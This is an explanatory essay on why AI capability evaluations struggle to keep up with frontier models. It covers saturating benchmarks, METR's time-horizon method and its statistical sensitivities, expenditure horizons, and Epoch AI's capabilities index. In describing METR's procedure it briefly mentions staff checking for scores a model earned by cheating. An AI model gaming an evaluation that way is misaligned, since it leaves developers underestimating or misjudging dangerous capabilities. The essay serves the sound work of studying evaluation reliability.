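Long tasks are also slow to run, so evaluators use few of them. In September 2026, METR had ten business days of access to Claude Opus 5.5 before its release and tested it on five tasks. If those had been pass-or-fail tasks and the model had failed all five, the result would have ruled out only success rates above about 45%, at 95% confidence.

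Experts are scarce too. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) contains 50 unpublished problems from about thirty specialists in theoretical physics. Each problem had to relate to current research and have an answer that was easy to check, hard to guess and impossible to look up. This excluded anything the specialists meant to publish soon, so many took a calculation from a recent paper and changed it. A world expert could solve a typical problem in a day or less, but physicists in neighbouring fields would need much longer, so few people are qualified to check any given answer.

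Grading took further work. The same formula can be written in many ways, so Chandra and colleagues supplied values for the quantities and asked for numbers. After the final runs, they still found two questions whose conventions they had not fully specified, and they had to accept more than one answer.

### When the model is better than the examiners

With web access and ordinary software tools, GPT-6 Astra solved 49 of the 50 problems in Chandra and colleagues' set, at an average cost of under $3 each. In February 2025, *Theoretical Physics Benchmark (TPBench)* (2025) reported that its research-level problems were "mostly unsolved". The two sets differ, but Chandra and colleagues judge their problems to be more advanced on average than other collections. So research-level calculations went from mostly unsolved to nearly all solved in about 20 months.

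Several more of Astra's answers seemed wrong at first because of subtle errors in the specialists' own solutions, which the specialists found when they looked again. Every corrected solution agreed with Astra's. The one remaining failure was on a problem that no model solved, and its intended solution involves some play on the terms of the question.

This should happen once a model makes fewer mistakes than its examiners. Suppose the answer key is right 94% of the time and the model's errors are unrelated to the key's. If the model is right 60% of the time, only about one in twelve of its disagreements with the key are cases where the model is right and the key is wrong. If the model is right 98% of the time, about three in four are, so most of the answers that examiners marked wrong by trusting the key would be correct.

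In a dangerous capability evaluation, an error like this makes the model look weaker than it is, so a developer could rule out a capability that the model has. Rechecking the questions where the model's answer differs from the key catches these errors, but it misses any question where both have the same wrong answer. Some disputes are also harder to settle than those in physics, where experts can redo the calculation. If a model's answer differs from a virologist's on whether a protocol for making a pathogen would work, nobody should run the experiment that would settle it.

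The test is still useful for weaker models. Two models that anyone can download, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and GLM 5.3, solved 27 and 21 problems. Each model had only one run, so small differences mean little.

Chandra and colleagues do not think a nearly perfect score makes Astra a physicist. In their experience, which they could not quantify, current models are poor at choosing interesting problems and at switching to a related problem when the original proves too hard. If they are right, another 50 difficult calculations would not test most of what still separates models from researchers. A test of judgement would measure more of that difference, but people would have to grade it.

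### Can models write the tests?

If models could design good evaluations, the supply of tests would grow along with the abilities they measure. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), published in November, covers METR's test of this ability. Models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers scored the designs. The staff considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America, which drew on reporting by MIT Technology Review. But models are improving at the task, with METR rating recent ones such as Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. That bar is presumably lower than being useful to METR, or the two findings would conflict.

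Others have noticed the same weakness. Burnham says the bottleneck for Epoch AI's set of open mathematical problems is thinking of problems, and that models are not very good at finding suitable ones. Chandra and colleagues report that models asked to invent physics problems dwell on details that a person might find uninteresting.

Models are more helpful with the programming. Adamczewski guesses that they make him about twice as fast, though he warns that people estimate this badly. In the earlier example, if both sides moved twice as fast, a test would take three months to build and then be useful for three months. Test-makers could still cover the whole year, but they would have to finish new tests twice as often, which would take twice as many good ideas.

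If models learn to design useful tests, developers will have to decide how far to trust tests written by the same models they are testing. Anthropic has acknowledged a smaller version of this risk in its use of Opus 4.6 to debug the software used to evaluate that model.

### How far behind can the tests fall?

Bova and colleagues model mathematically what happens when there is too little testing. They place danger on a single scale and order tests by the severity each can detect. A system whose true level is y fails every test above y. Below y, tests detect its ability imperfectly, at a rate k per unit of the scale, which is higher when testing is denser or more reliable. The estimated danger is the highest level any test has detected.

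The estimate is below some level x only if every test between x and y has missed. If k is constant, the probability of this is exp(−k(y − x)). The estimate is therefore usually too low, and the average shortfall is about 1/k once y is well above zero.

For example, suppose danger is measured on a scale from 0 to 10, with the danger threshold at 5, and rises by one unit with each generation of models. With k = 2, the estimate is about half a unit too low on average, and by the time the true level reaches 6, the chance that the tests have detected the crossing is 1 − exp(−2), or 86%. With k = 0.5, the average shortfall approaches two units, and the chance of detection by level 6 falls to 39%.

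Next suppose that nobody has built enough tests for the upper part of the scale, so that k drops to 0.1 above level 6. These rates reproduce the results that Bova and colleagues report:

| k up to level 6 | k above level 6 | Average lag in generations, if the crossing is detected | Chance of missing the crossing entirely |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 0.5 | under 0.01% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | about 1.5 | 8% |
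| 2 | 0.1 | just under 0.5 | 9% |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 1.27 | 41% |

The average lag is shorter in the last row than in the second, although the testing is worse. The average includes only the crossings the tests detect, and thin testing misses many that would have been detected late. A developer that looked only at how quickly past alarms had been raised could therefore think its testing had improved.

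Bova and colleagues recommend dividing a fixed budget between tests near the current frontier and tests for more severe dangers. If all the money goes to the frontier, each underestimate leads evaluators to aim the next tests too low, and the error grows. If it all goes to tests for severe dangers, nobody sees danger rising towards that level, and governments and companies have less time to prepare. Evaluators who start late have to build more in less time and know less about the trend.

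Evaluators can partly make up for the time it takes to build tests by making some in advance that every current model fails, which leaves room to measure later models. But such a test is hard to validate, since a model may fail because the task is difficult or because the grading is wrong. Anthropic plans to drop its DNA-fragment test for this reason, even though models could still score higher on it.

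The numbers in the table are illustrative, and nobody has measured k for a real set of evaluations. Bova and colleagues say their assumptions are unlikely to hold in practice. They ignore false alarms and use a single scale, which cannot represent a model that knows virology well but plans badly. Their estimate is also a lower bound, so a low value is reassuring only if there is independent reason to think k is high.

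### Tests without a fixed ceiling

Some tests have no known maximum score. The most ambitious are made up of unsolved problems. *OpenProblemBench* (2026) contains 82 from mathematics and theoretical physics, chosen because a proposed solution would be comparatively easy to check. But Chandra and colleagues list several important open problems that AI solved in 2026, including the Millennium Prize problem on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow.

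An open problem can also be used only once, because later models may learn the published solution. Evaluators can partly avoid this by giving several models the same new problems at the same time. *PHYRD* (2026), a physics benchmark with 106 problems, plans to keep adding date-stamped problems from newly published research.

Open problems are better for showing that a model has dangerous capabilities than for ruling them out. Solving one shows exceptional ability, but a model that fails all 82 might still help a novice grow a known virus, because that doesn't require solving any of them.

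Optimisation tasks, in which a model has to make something faster or better, are easier to relate to human work. In the NanoGPT speedrun, volunteers compete to train a small language model as quickly as possible, and since May 2024 they have cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two. METR estimated that each further 1% improvement takes a person about 16 hours and costs roughly $2,500. It then gave six models up to $10,000 per run to improve on the record from March 2026. The Decoder reported that GPT-5.5 gained about 1% and Claude Opus 4.8 about 1.5%. The apparent gains of two older models turned out to be noise.

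This is an absolute measure, because it compares the model's spending with what people would spend on the same improvement. It is uncertain because the human cost comes from interviews with two contributors and an AI model's estimate. Each record also makes the next improvement harder to find, so a 1% gain in 2027 may require more skill than a 1% gain in 2026. And the lack of a ceiling leaves open where to set the danger threshold. Opus 4.6 exceeded the 300-fold speed-up of chip code that Anthropic equates with about 40 hours of expert work, yet the company did not think the model could replace a junior researcher.

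A test that pits models against each other cannot saturate in the usual way, because the opponents improve too. Epoch AI suggests long runs of strategic card games such as Magic: The Gathering, which would also show whether a model learns from experience. But a win rate depends on the opponent. A model that wins 70% of its matches this year might win only half against next year's opponents without having changed, and neither figure would show whether it could break into a hospital's network. Testers could keep the same opponent every year to get a fixed standard, but eventually a model would beat it every time.

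## Does measuring tasks in human working time avoid the ceiling?

METR's time horizon is the best-known attempt at an absolute measure that models will not outgrow. It is the length of task, in human working time, at which a model is expected to succeed half the time. METR proposed it in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), partly because individual benchmarks were saturating ever faster and could not compare models as far apart as GPT-2 and Claude 3.7. A model with a two-hour horizon has an even chance of completing work that takes a skilled person two hours, and it usually finishes such work several times faster than the person would.

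### From timed tasks to a horizon

METR starts by timing people on its tasks. Its web page *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, which it updates with new results, describes these people as professionals in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the models, and a program scores their work. Each task usually gets about four human attempts, according to Nguyen and Fithian's *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026). METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times, so a task that one person finishes in two hours and another in eight counts as a four-hour task.

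The model then attempts every task, usually six to eight times. METR's staff look for scores the model earned by cheating, and check that it had enough computation to finish. In theory the runs take about a day, but with repairs and checks an evaluation takes at least one or two weeks.

Finally METR fits a curve to the model's successes and failures:

p = σ(β(log h − log t)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

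Here p is the model's chance of success on a task that takes a person time t, and σ converts any number into a probability. The fit finds the values of h and β that make the model's results most likely. When t equals h, the expression inside σ is zero and p is 50%, so h is the 50% time horizon. β controls how steeply success falls as tasks get longer.

A model with h = 12 hours and β = 0.6 has about an 82% chance of success on a one-hour task, since σ(0.6 × (log 12 − log 1)) ≈ σ(1.49) ≈ 0.82, using natural logarithms. Because σ(log 4) = 0.8, its 80% horizon is 12 × (1/4)^(1/0.6), or about 1.2 hours. The model therefore has a 50% chance of success on 12-hour tasks, but an 80% chance only on tasks about a tenth as long. METR's results for Claude Opus 4.6 were almost exactly the same, with a 50% horizon of 11 hours 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of about 1 hour 10 minutes.

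A model with an even chance of success across a group of tasks can have very different chances on individual tasks. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. Of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always solved about a third, never solved another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

### Does an hour always measure the same thing?

The scale looks absolute because its unit, human working time, doesn't depend on how other models perform. A 12-hour horizon would mean the same thing if no other model existed, and Nguyen and Fithian consider this external anchor the key idea of METR's chart. The anchor should also make the test easy to extend. Once models can do eight-hour tasks, METR can add 30-hour tasks to the same scale and keep its old results.

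METR extended the scale in January 2026, when it enlarged its suite from 170 tasks to 228. According to METR, the number of tasks of eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. This made the results more precise. For Claude Opus 4.5, the top of the confidence interval fell from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times.

But the old results changed as well, even though the models had not. GPT-5's horizon rose by 55%, from 138 minutes to 214, and that of one version of GPT-4 fell by 57%, from 8.5 minutes to 3.6. The doubling time for horizons from 2023 onwards fell from 165 days to 131. METR thinks it likely that the new tasks come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty. Two sets of tasks can take people equally long and still differ in how hard they are for a model, so human time alone doesn't determine the scale. Nguyen and Fithian also find that two-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost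 equally difficult for models, so the scale is unevenly spaced.

The differences between fields are larger. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) applied the method to other benchmarks. It left out those where doubling a task's length raised the odds of failure by less than 28% for more than half of the models, because human time then predicted success too weakly for a horizon to be meaningful. (In the worked example the odds rise by 52%.) The remaining fields showed similar exponential growth but very different horizons, and METR expects horizons across all economically valuable work to span several orders of magnitude. A 12-hour horizon in software therefore can't be used to infer a horizon for virology. Someone would have to time people on biological work and then check that those times predict how often models succeed.

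### The ceiling returns

In February 2026, METR estimated 12 hours for Opus 4.6, twice its estimate for GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released two months earlier. But the confidence interval ran from 5 hours to 66 (Lee, 2026, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*). David Rein of METR wrote, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it."

The interval was so wide because the fit needs long tasks that the model fails as well as shorter ones that it solves, and METR had few tasks left that the model failed. In *i underestimated ai capabilities again*, Ajeya Cotra of METR counted 19 software engineering tasks of more than eight hours. Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time, and four reliably. No task in the suite was longer than 30 hours, so the top of the interval was more than twice as long as any task METR had tried. Lee concluded that nobody could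 tell whether progress had sped up that winter or the jump was a statistical artefact.

The lower bound of the interval was still informative, since it showed that the model could do some substantial work. But ruling out a dangerous capability depends on the upper bound. The time horizon failed in the same way as an ordinary benchmark, but the failure was easier to miss because METR's curve still produced a plausible number of hours, while a saturated benchmark shows a score near 100%.

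In May 2026, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks.

### How much the 12-hour figure depends on the method

Near the ceiling, choices that hardly affect weaker models start to matter. In a note from March 2026, METR recalculated the horizon of Opus 4.6 in several ways:

| Method | 50% horizon of Opus 4.6 |
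|---|---|
| METR's standard method | 11 h 59 min |
| Every task under 15 minutes counted as solved | 9 h |
| One value of β for all models | about 8 h 20 min |
| Correction for errors in the human times | 7 h 38 min |
| Publicly available tasks left out | 7 h 11 min |
| Public tasks left out and human times corrected | 5 h 20 min |

In the second row, the model's 50% horizon falls even though its results improve, because of the shape of the fitted curve. The curve predicts almost certain success on very short tasks. Opus 4.6 occasionally failed such tasks, and the fit could accommodate those failures only by making the whole curve flatter. A flatter curve also falls more slowly as tasks get longer, so it reaches 50% at a longer task. Without the failures on very short tasks, the curve is steeper, the 50% horizon drops to nine hours, and the 80% horizon almost doubles to over two hours.

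Using one β for all models avoids some of this distortion. When METR compared how well the methods predicted results on task families left out of the fit, the single β did best. Nguyen and Fithian also found that it beat METR's standard method on 11 of 12 measures of accuracy. On this evidence, a figure of about eight hours had better support than the 12 hours that most people quoted. However, Nguyen and Fithian propose a more elaborate method that predicts better still.

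Errors in the human times also push the figure up. METR estimates that 80% of individual timings are within a factor of three of a task's true length. Where nobody had completed a task under timed conditions, METR used a researcher's estimate, and 80% of those are within a factor of four. The largest values in any set of noisy measurements tend to be overestimates, so the longest tasks are probably shorter than METR's records show. METR's correction for this lowers the horizon of Opus 4.6 by 36%, but METR considers anything from no reduction to 60% possible.

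The public tasks make up only 15% of the suite, but leaving them out cuts the horizon by 40%. Almost all of the difference comes from five machine learning problems from RE-Bench. On four of them, Opus 4.5 succeeded at most half the time, while Opus 4.6 succeeded 86% to 100% of the time. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained Opus 4.6 on any of the public tasks, and METR found no sign in simple checks that the model had memorised the RE-Bench ones. The more likely explanation is that Opus 4.6 is especially good at optimisation problems and that a few tasks can swing the result.

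Reasonable alternatives generally stay within the confidence interval, and METR takes some comfort from this. But the interval runs from less than one working day to more than eight, so an alternative would have to change the estimate a lot to fall outside it.

METR's growth trend is more reliable than its individual time horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) repeated the analysis with the uncertainty in human times included, and the doubling time changed by no more than 10%. If every human time were twice as long as it should be, every horizon would be too, but the growth rate would stay the same. The horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if the errors all pointed the same way. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR gave its harder tasks to stronger people, which would make the error grow with task length and change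 the doubling time.

A reliable trend is useful for forecasting even when the level is unreliable. But a capability threshold is a level, so a developer deciding whether a model has crossed it needs the less reliable number. The error does limited harm while growth is this fast. If horizons double every four months, an error of a factor of 2.3 amounts to about five months of progress, which a developer could allow for by adopting stronger safeguards five months before the estimated crossing.

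### The extension to 200 hours

Kinniment and colleagues published METR's next extension in November 2026, with tasks of up to 200 hours, or five 40-hour weeks. They estimate that horizons double every 3.6 months, with an interval from 2.1 to 4.9. The January suite gave a doubling time of 131 days, or about 4.3 months. Because that is inside the interval, the new estimate is not clear evidence that progress has accelerated.

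Few of the new tasks have formal human baselines. At $150 an hour, having two people do a single 200-hour task would cost $60,000. Even in January, METR had timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and it relied on estimates for the rest. If estimates for the longest tasks are as rough as the ones METR could check, a task listed at 200 hours might take 50 hours or 800. The estimates for the longest tasks may well be rougher, since METR could check an estimate only where someone had finished the task.

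At its upper end, the scale depends on experts' estimates of how long a person would need, rather than on how long people took. It is therefore partly a qualitative assessment, although the results are still given in hours.

The update also added more open-ended tasks, and models did worse where the work requires judgement and feedback comes slowly. Newsroom America reports that they fell short of people at scoring philosophical arguments and designing evaluations. It relates this to reinforcement learning, a training method that rewards a model for good results. The method works well in coding and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer, but is harder to apply to a decision such as which research direction to pursue. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor was not surprised by the weakness. He welcomed the more creative tasks but thought a fuller understanding needed much more work.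 A single horizon can't represent a model that is excellent at checkable work and mediocre at the rest. If a dangerous project depends on both kinds of work, the model's weaker ability may decide whether it succeeds.

At the measured pace, extending the limit from 16 hours to 200 would add about 13 months. The increase is 12.5-fold, or about 3.6 doublings at 3.6 months each. The interval's fastest and slowest rates give just under 8 months and about 18 months. Models reached the old limit around May 2026, so they would reach the new one in about June 2027, seven months after METR published the new results.

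Even this may be generous, because a suite stops being reliable before models reach its longest task. The old suite's longest tasks took almost 30 hours, but it was reliable only up to about 16. If the new one also becomes unreliable at a little over half its maximum length, its limit is about 107 hours. On the current trend, models would reach that in ten months, around March 2027. Claude Mythos 5.2 has already solved most of METR's month-long research tasks, and a month of full-time work is roughly 160 hours. If METR judged the length of those tasks correctly, the best models are already near the top of the new scale for at least one kind of work.

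### Do the tasks resemble real work?

Nathan Witkin makes the most sweeping criticism in *Against the METR graph*. He thinks the chart provides almost no evidence about whether AI will soon replace large numbers of workers. Part of his argument draws on differences METR itself had listed between its tasks and real jobs. A program scores every result, which leaves little room for value judgements. The model never has to cooperate or compete with anyone, seldom has to conserve a scarce resource, and is rarely penalised for a mistake.

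METR agrees that its tasks are cleaner than most paid work. It found that models did worse on messier tasks, and that their performance dropped substantially when people judged the work as a whole instead of relying on an automatic score. It also warns that an eight-hour horizon doesn't mean a model can do a professional's daily work. The better comparison is what a new employee or freelancer unfamiliar with the project could do in eight hours.

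These differences can make a measured horizon either overstate or understate a dangerous capability. One mistake may alert the defenders of a network to an intruder, so a horizon measured without opponents probably overstates what a model could do there. A developer that relied on it would err on the side of caution. But Cotra notes that AI agents have managed some very precisely specified projects, such as writing a web browser or a compiler, that would take people weeks or months. They did better than expected from their measured horizons. If a harmful project could be specified and checked equally well, agents might manage it long before their measured horizons reached the time it would take people.

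Witkin also objects that METR timed an "exceedingly small, biased sample" of its own peers. METR confirms on its page that most of the people it timed attended one of the world's top 100 universities. Their skill would make the recorded times too short for an average programmer, but METR thinks the times are probably too long for an expert at work, because its contractors came to each task without any background. The horizon may therefore be too low or too high, depending on whose working time it should represent. METR also left out failed attempts, since people often failed for reasons that had little to do with the task. ErnestScribbler finds that including them raises horizons by 28% to 47%.

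Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of the AI industry, has argued that 50% success is a low bar, since few employers would accept work that is wrong half the time. METR replies that it also publishes 80% horizons, which are shorter but grow at a similar rate. Measuring a 99% horizon would require many more very short tasks, and a few broken ones would distort the result. In the worked example, the 99% horizon is about 20 seconds.

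A 50% success rate is too high a threshold for ruling out a dangerous capability. An attacker may be satisfied with occasional success, so a developer needs to know the length of task at which the model almost always fails. In the worked example, the model still has a 33% chance of success on a 40-hour task and a 16% chance on a 200-hour task, and its chance doesn't fall to 10% until about 470 hours. These figures are all extrapolations, because METR's suite at the time had no tasks as long as 30 hours. Repeated attempts would help an attacker less than the percentages imply, because models fail some tasks every time, as GPT-5 did. For the same reason, a developer can't tell from the percentage alone which long tasks a model can do.

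In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam compares the horizon with records of how AI companies' staff use their models. Naam estimates that the 80% horizon on real research tasks is about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, after allowing for unclear requests and faulty tools. Extrapolating METR's chart gives horizons of roughly six and nine hours, which are 41 and 33 times as long.

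METR had anticipated part of this gap. According to Naam, it estimated that an expert in the relevant field might be up to ten times faster than the people it timed. A task that counts as ten hours on METR's scale could then take an experienced employee one hour. The remaining gap would be a factor of three or four, which messier work might explain. The extrapolation may also be wrong, since Naam derives it from the Epoch Capabilities Index, Epoch AI's single scale of model capability, rather than from horizons METR measured. Models are also improving in real use. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* reports that success on two-to-four-hour tasks doubled from 23% to 46% between March and October.

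Naam's comparison is a strong argument against using the chart to predict when AI will automate research. It is a weaker argument against using the chart to rule out danger, because a test that overstates models' capabilities would raise false alarms but would rarely miss a real danger. But if models really are 30 times less capable at dangerous work than on METR's tasks, the scale will stop being able to rule out that work about five doublings, or a year and a half, earlier than necessary.

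### Measuring in money

METR has also proposed a measure based on cost instead of human time. The expenditure horizon is the budget at which a model achieves the same improvement as people do for the same money. The model achieves more than people on smaller budgets and less on larger ones. METR had noticed that AI agents often make cheap, easy progress faster than people do and then fall behind as the budget grows.

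METR first tried this on the NanoGPT speedrun, where it estimates that people would need to spend about $2,500 to achieve a further 1% improvement. The Decoder reports that the six models had expenditure horizons between $0 and $3,300. For $3,300, people would have achieved an improvement of about 1.3%. The contest's maintainer thought that about 70% of the models' ideas could in principle go into the project, though many were not very original.

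Unlike a pass-or-fail task, the new measure registers small differences in how much a model improves something, and it combines human labour, the cost of running the model and the cost of experiments in one unit. It has no maximum score, but it still has a ceiling, because METR allowed each model at most $10,000 per run. If a model did better than people at every budget up to that limit, the two curves would not cross, and METR would know only that the horizon was above $10,000. A larger budget would raise the ceiling, as longer tasks do for the time horizon, but it would again make testing more expensive.

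Prices affect the result too. Suppose that a model's improvements grow with the square root of the amount spent on it, and that its expenditure horizon is $3,300. If running the model and its experiments then becomes half as expensive, the horizon doubles to $6,600, even though the model can't do anything new. The lower price would matter for safety because it would help an attacker with little money. But a developer whose threshold concerns ability would have to separate the effect of price from that of ability.

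Applying the measure to dangerous work would also require estimating what people spend to get the same result. METR's estimate for the speedrun was very uncertain, even with 82 documented improvements to draw on. There is no comparable public record for biological weapons development.

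## Can models be placed on one scale by comparing them with each other?

The time horizon and the expenditure horizon both depend on records of human work, which are scarce for the most dangerous tasks. Evaluators can do without these records by comparing models with each other and using the results to calculate each model's position on a common scale.

### From wins to ratings

Chess has ranked its players in this way for decades. The usual mathematical basis is the Bradley–Terry model, which gives every player a strength. If player A has strength a and player B has strength b, then

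P(A beats B) = a / (a + b)

A player three times as strong as an opponent should win 75% of their games. Nobody observes strength directly, so a program estimates it by finding the values that make the recorded results most likely. It can compare two players who have never met if a chain of other opponents links them. If A beats B in 75% of games and B beats C in 75%, each has odds of 3 to 1. Multiplying these gives A odds of 9 to 1 against C, so A should win 90% of their games.

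An Elo rating is the logarithm of this strength, scaled so that a lead of 400 points means 10-to-1 odds of winning. A lead of 100 points gives about a 64% chance of winning, whether the players are beginners or grandmasters. Some leaderboards rate AI models the same way, by asking users which of two answers they prefer.

The method assumes that strength has only one dimension. If model A usually beats B, B usually beats C and C usually beats A, as in rock-paper-scissors, no single score for each model can fit the results. The method also can't rank contestants that keep drawing with each other. In *General capability*, an essay on measures of AI progress, Gregory Lewis (2026) notes that the best chess programs make so few serious mistakes that they keep drawing from the normal starting position. Tournament organisers now start them from unbalanced positions to find out which is better.

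### Tests as opponents

Item response theory is a statistical method that estimates the ability of test-takers and the difficulty of questions together. It works like Elo, with the question as the opponent and a correct answer as a win. The simplest version uses the Elo formula with different units. The chance of a correct answer is σ(C − D), where C is the test-taker's ability, D is the question's difficulty, and σ is the same function that METR uses to fit time horizons.

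The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) applies the framework of Ho and colleagues to continuously updated results. It treats each benchmark as one large question:

score = σ(α(C − D))

A model whose capability C equals the benchmark's difficulty D should score 50%. The slope α determines how quickly scores rise around that point. In an example from Epoch AI's *Methodology*, the benchmarks WeirdML and ARC-AGI are equally difficult, at 145.4, but have slopes of 0.08 and 0.21. To improve from 20% to 80%, a model must gain about 35 index points on WeirdML but only 13 on ARC-AGI. ARC-AGI therefore separates models of similar capability better, but over a narrower range.

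Overlapping tests connect models that have no test in common. Suppose an old test and a new one both have a slope of 0.1:

| Model | Old test | New test | Position |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | – | Level with the old test |
| B | 88% | 27% | 20 points above the old test, 10 below the new one |
| C | – | 50% | Level with the new test |

The estimate that C is 30 points more capable than A depends entirely on Model B, whose results show that the new test is 30 points harder than the old one. If B's developer had trained it on material similar to the new test and raised its score there to 50%, the new test would seem only 20 points harder, and C's estimated capability would drop by 10 points even though C had not changed.

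In practice many models connect the tests, which reduces the effect of such errors, but the data connecting them are sparse. Lewis counts about 50 benchmarks and 200 models, with most models tested on fewer than half of the benchmarks. By comparison, a test of human ability may have hundreds of questions and thousands of test-takers.

The zero and the unit are arbitrary. If Epoch AI added 20 points to every model and every benchmark, all the predicted scores would stay the same. It has chosen to put Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Epoch AI gives these values for some leading models:

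| Model | Released | Index | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 126.2 | 120.8–130.1 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.7 | 140.9–143.7 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150 | none, because it defines the scale |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 155.0 | 153.3–156.6 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 162.5 | 159.3–165.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July 2026 | 161.1 | 158.7–164.4 |
| Claude Opus 5 | July 2026 | 161.6 | 158.9–164.7 |

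The last three models are within a point and a half of each other, and their intervals are about six points wide, so the index could not reliably show which was best.

In September 2024 OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Since then the highest index value has risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 points a year for non-reasoning models. Between GPT-5 and Claude Fable 5, the highest value rose by 12.5 points in ten months, or about 15 points a year. These figures are rough because Epoch AI refits the whole index when new results arrive, which can slightly shift even old models' values.

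### Near the top of a test

The index has no maximum because harder tests can extend it upwards, and Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* advertised it as "saturation-proof". Older models keep their places when a test saturates, but placing a new model still requires tests that it partly fails.

Suppose Epoch AI had only one test, with 100 questions and a slope of 1. Rearranging the formula gives C = D + ln(p / (1 − p)), where p is the share of correct answers. A model that gets 51 questions right instead of 50 gains 0.04 units. A model that gets 99 right instead of 98 gains 0.70 units, over 17 times as much. The formula gives an infinite capability for a perfect score. Epoch AI avoids this by treating a perfect score as 99.9%, which would make the hundredth question worth 2.3 units, a figure determined by the choice of cutoff rather than by the model.

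One ambiguous question could move a model's score from 98% to 99%. On a test as steep as ARC-AGI, that step corresponds to about 3.3 index points, or nearly three months of progress at 14 points a year.

Combining many tests keeps the estimate from jumping about like this, because scores near the ceiling get little weight. The precision a test adds is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the model's score, so about 13 tests with scores of 98% would locate a model as precisely as one comparable test with a score of 50%. As models approach the top of more tests, the index becomes less certain.

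Epoch AI's index includes a model only if at least four of its scores are between 10% and 90%, after adjusting for features such as lucky guesses. A model that scored above 90% on every test would therefore have no index value. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is already near the top of ARC-AGI-3 and FrontierMath's hardest tier, so the index needs a steady supply of harder tests to keep working. But a few good new tests are enough to compare a new model with hundreds of older ones, without rerunning the older ones.

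*A benchmark is a sensor* uses Epoch AI's formula to explain how those tests trade off precision against range. If the questions are all about equally hard, the test is precise for models near that level and uninformative about the rest. If their difficulty varies widely, the test covers more models but has few questions at each level, so its results are noisier.

The choice of new tests also affects which model ranks higher. TRT Haber's *Yapay zekada liderlik yarışı* reported that the testing firm Artificial Analysis revised its combined index twice in the week after GPT-6 Astra's release. At first, Claude Fable 5.1 led Astra by 66 to 61. The firm then dropped the saturated GPQA Diamond benchmark and added others, and the lead shrank to 57 against 55. Three days later it added two more tests, of work in a computer terminal and of office automation, and both models scored 53. Although neither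 model had changed, the harder tests lowered both scores, and the gap closed because Astra was better at the kind of work they covered.

Epoch AI's method would treat the extra difficulty as a higher D, so the totals would not have to fall. But it would still favour models that are good at the added tests.

### Does a point always mean the same amount?

The type of scale determines whether anyone can say that progress has doubled, or that one model is only slightly better than another. An ordinal scale gives only an order, like the finishing places in a race. On an interval scale, equal differences represent equal amounts, so warming from 10°C to 20°C is the same increase as warming from 20°C to 30°C. A ratio scale also has a true zero, which makes multiples meaningful, so a 20 kg bag is twice as heavy as a 10 kg bag. Celsius has no true zero, so 20°C is not twice as hot as 10°C.

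Bradley–Terry strengths form a ratio scale of winning odds, since doubling a player's strength doubles the odds of winning against anyone. But these odds don't measure how much better one player is than another. Lewis gives the example of Alice, who is 10% more productive than Bob. An employer who can detect differences of 1% will almost always hire Alice, while one who notices only differences of 50% will often hire Bob. Alice's "job rating" would be far higher with the first employer, although neither candidate's productivity has changed.

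Epoch AI claims that its index has an interval scale. It says in its *FAQ* that the scale is linear, and that in theory a rise from 100 to 110 should be as "impressive" as one from 140 to 150. But Lewis argues that no current measure of AI capability has meaningful intervals.

Part of the argument is that the spacing comes from the curve Epoch AI assumes. On the logistic curve σ, improving from 50% to 73% on a test counts as much as improving from 88% to 95%. On a straight line cut off at 0% and 100%, the first improvement would count more than three times as much as the second. The data hardly favour either curve, as Lewis points out that the two explained 86.4% and 86.8% of the variation in scores in the analysis by Ho and colleagues. Lewis considers the dependence on the curve a fairly minor problem because it changes the fine detail more than the overall picture.

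A more serious objection is that test-makers design benchmarks to separate current models. If progress slowed while each new benchmark covered a narrower band of ability, small improvements would produce large gains in score, and the index could keep rising steadily. In principle the fit can correct for this, because narrower tests have steeper slopes. But the correction works only if every benchmark's curve has the same basic shape, differing only in position and steepness. Without that assumption, Lewis says, the results determine the order of the models but not the distances between them.

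Some evidence suggests that the tests did change. Lewis finds that benchmarks released since 2024 have slopes about 1.5 times as steep, on average, as those of earlier benchmarks. The ratio is about 2 without a statistical adjustment that pulls extreme estimates towards the rest. Many of the newer tests cover mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, and the reasoning models introduced in 2024 are particularly good at these. Some of the apparent acceleration that year may therefore come from a shift in what the index measures.

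Growth in the time horizon sped up at about the same time, which looks like independent confirmation. When Epoch AI launched the index, a gain of 5 points corresponded to roughly one doubling of the time horizon. At 14 points a year, the time horizon would double about every 130 days, which nearly matches METR's January estimate of 131.

But Lewis suspects that models seemed to improve faster on both measures because evaluators had started to use tests that separated them more sharply. About a quarter of METR's tasks are single steps of software work, and most of the others are longer projects, where small differences in reliability matter much more. A model that gets each step right 99% of the time completes 50 steps without an error 61% of the time, while one that gets each step right 98% of the time does so only 36% of the time. Steady improvement would therefore seem to accelerate as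 models moved on from the single steps to the projects, and METR's scores do start to rise faster at about that point.

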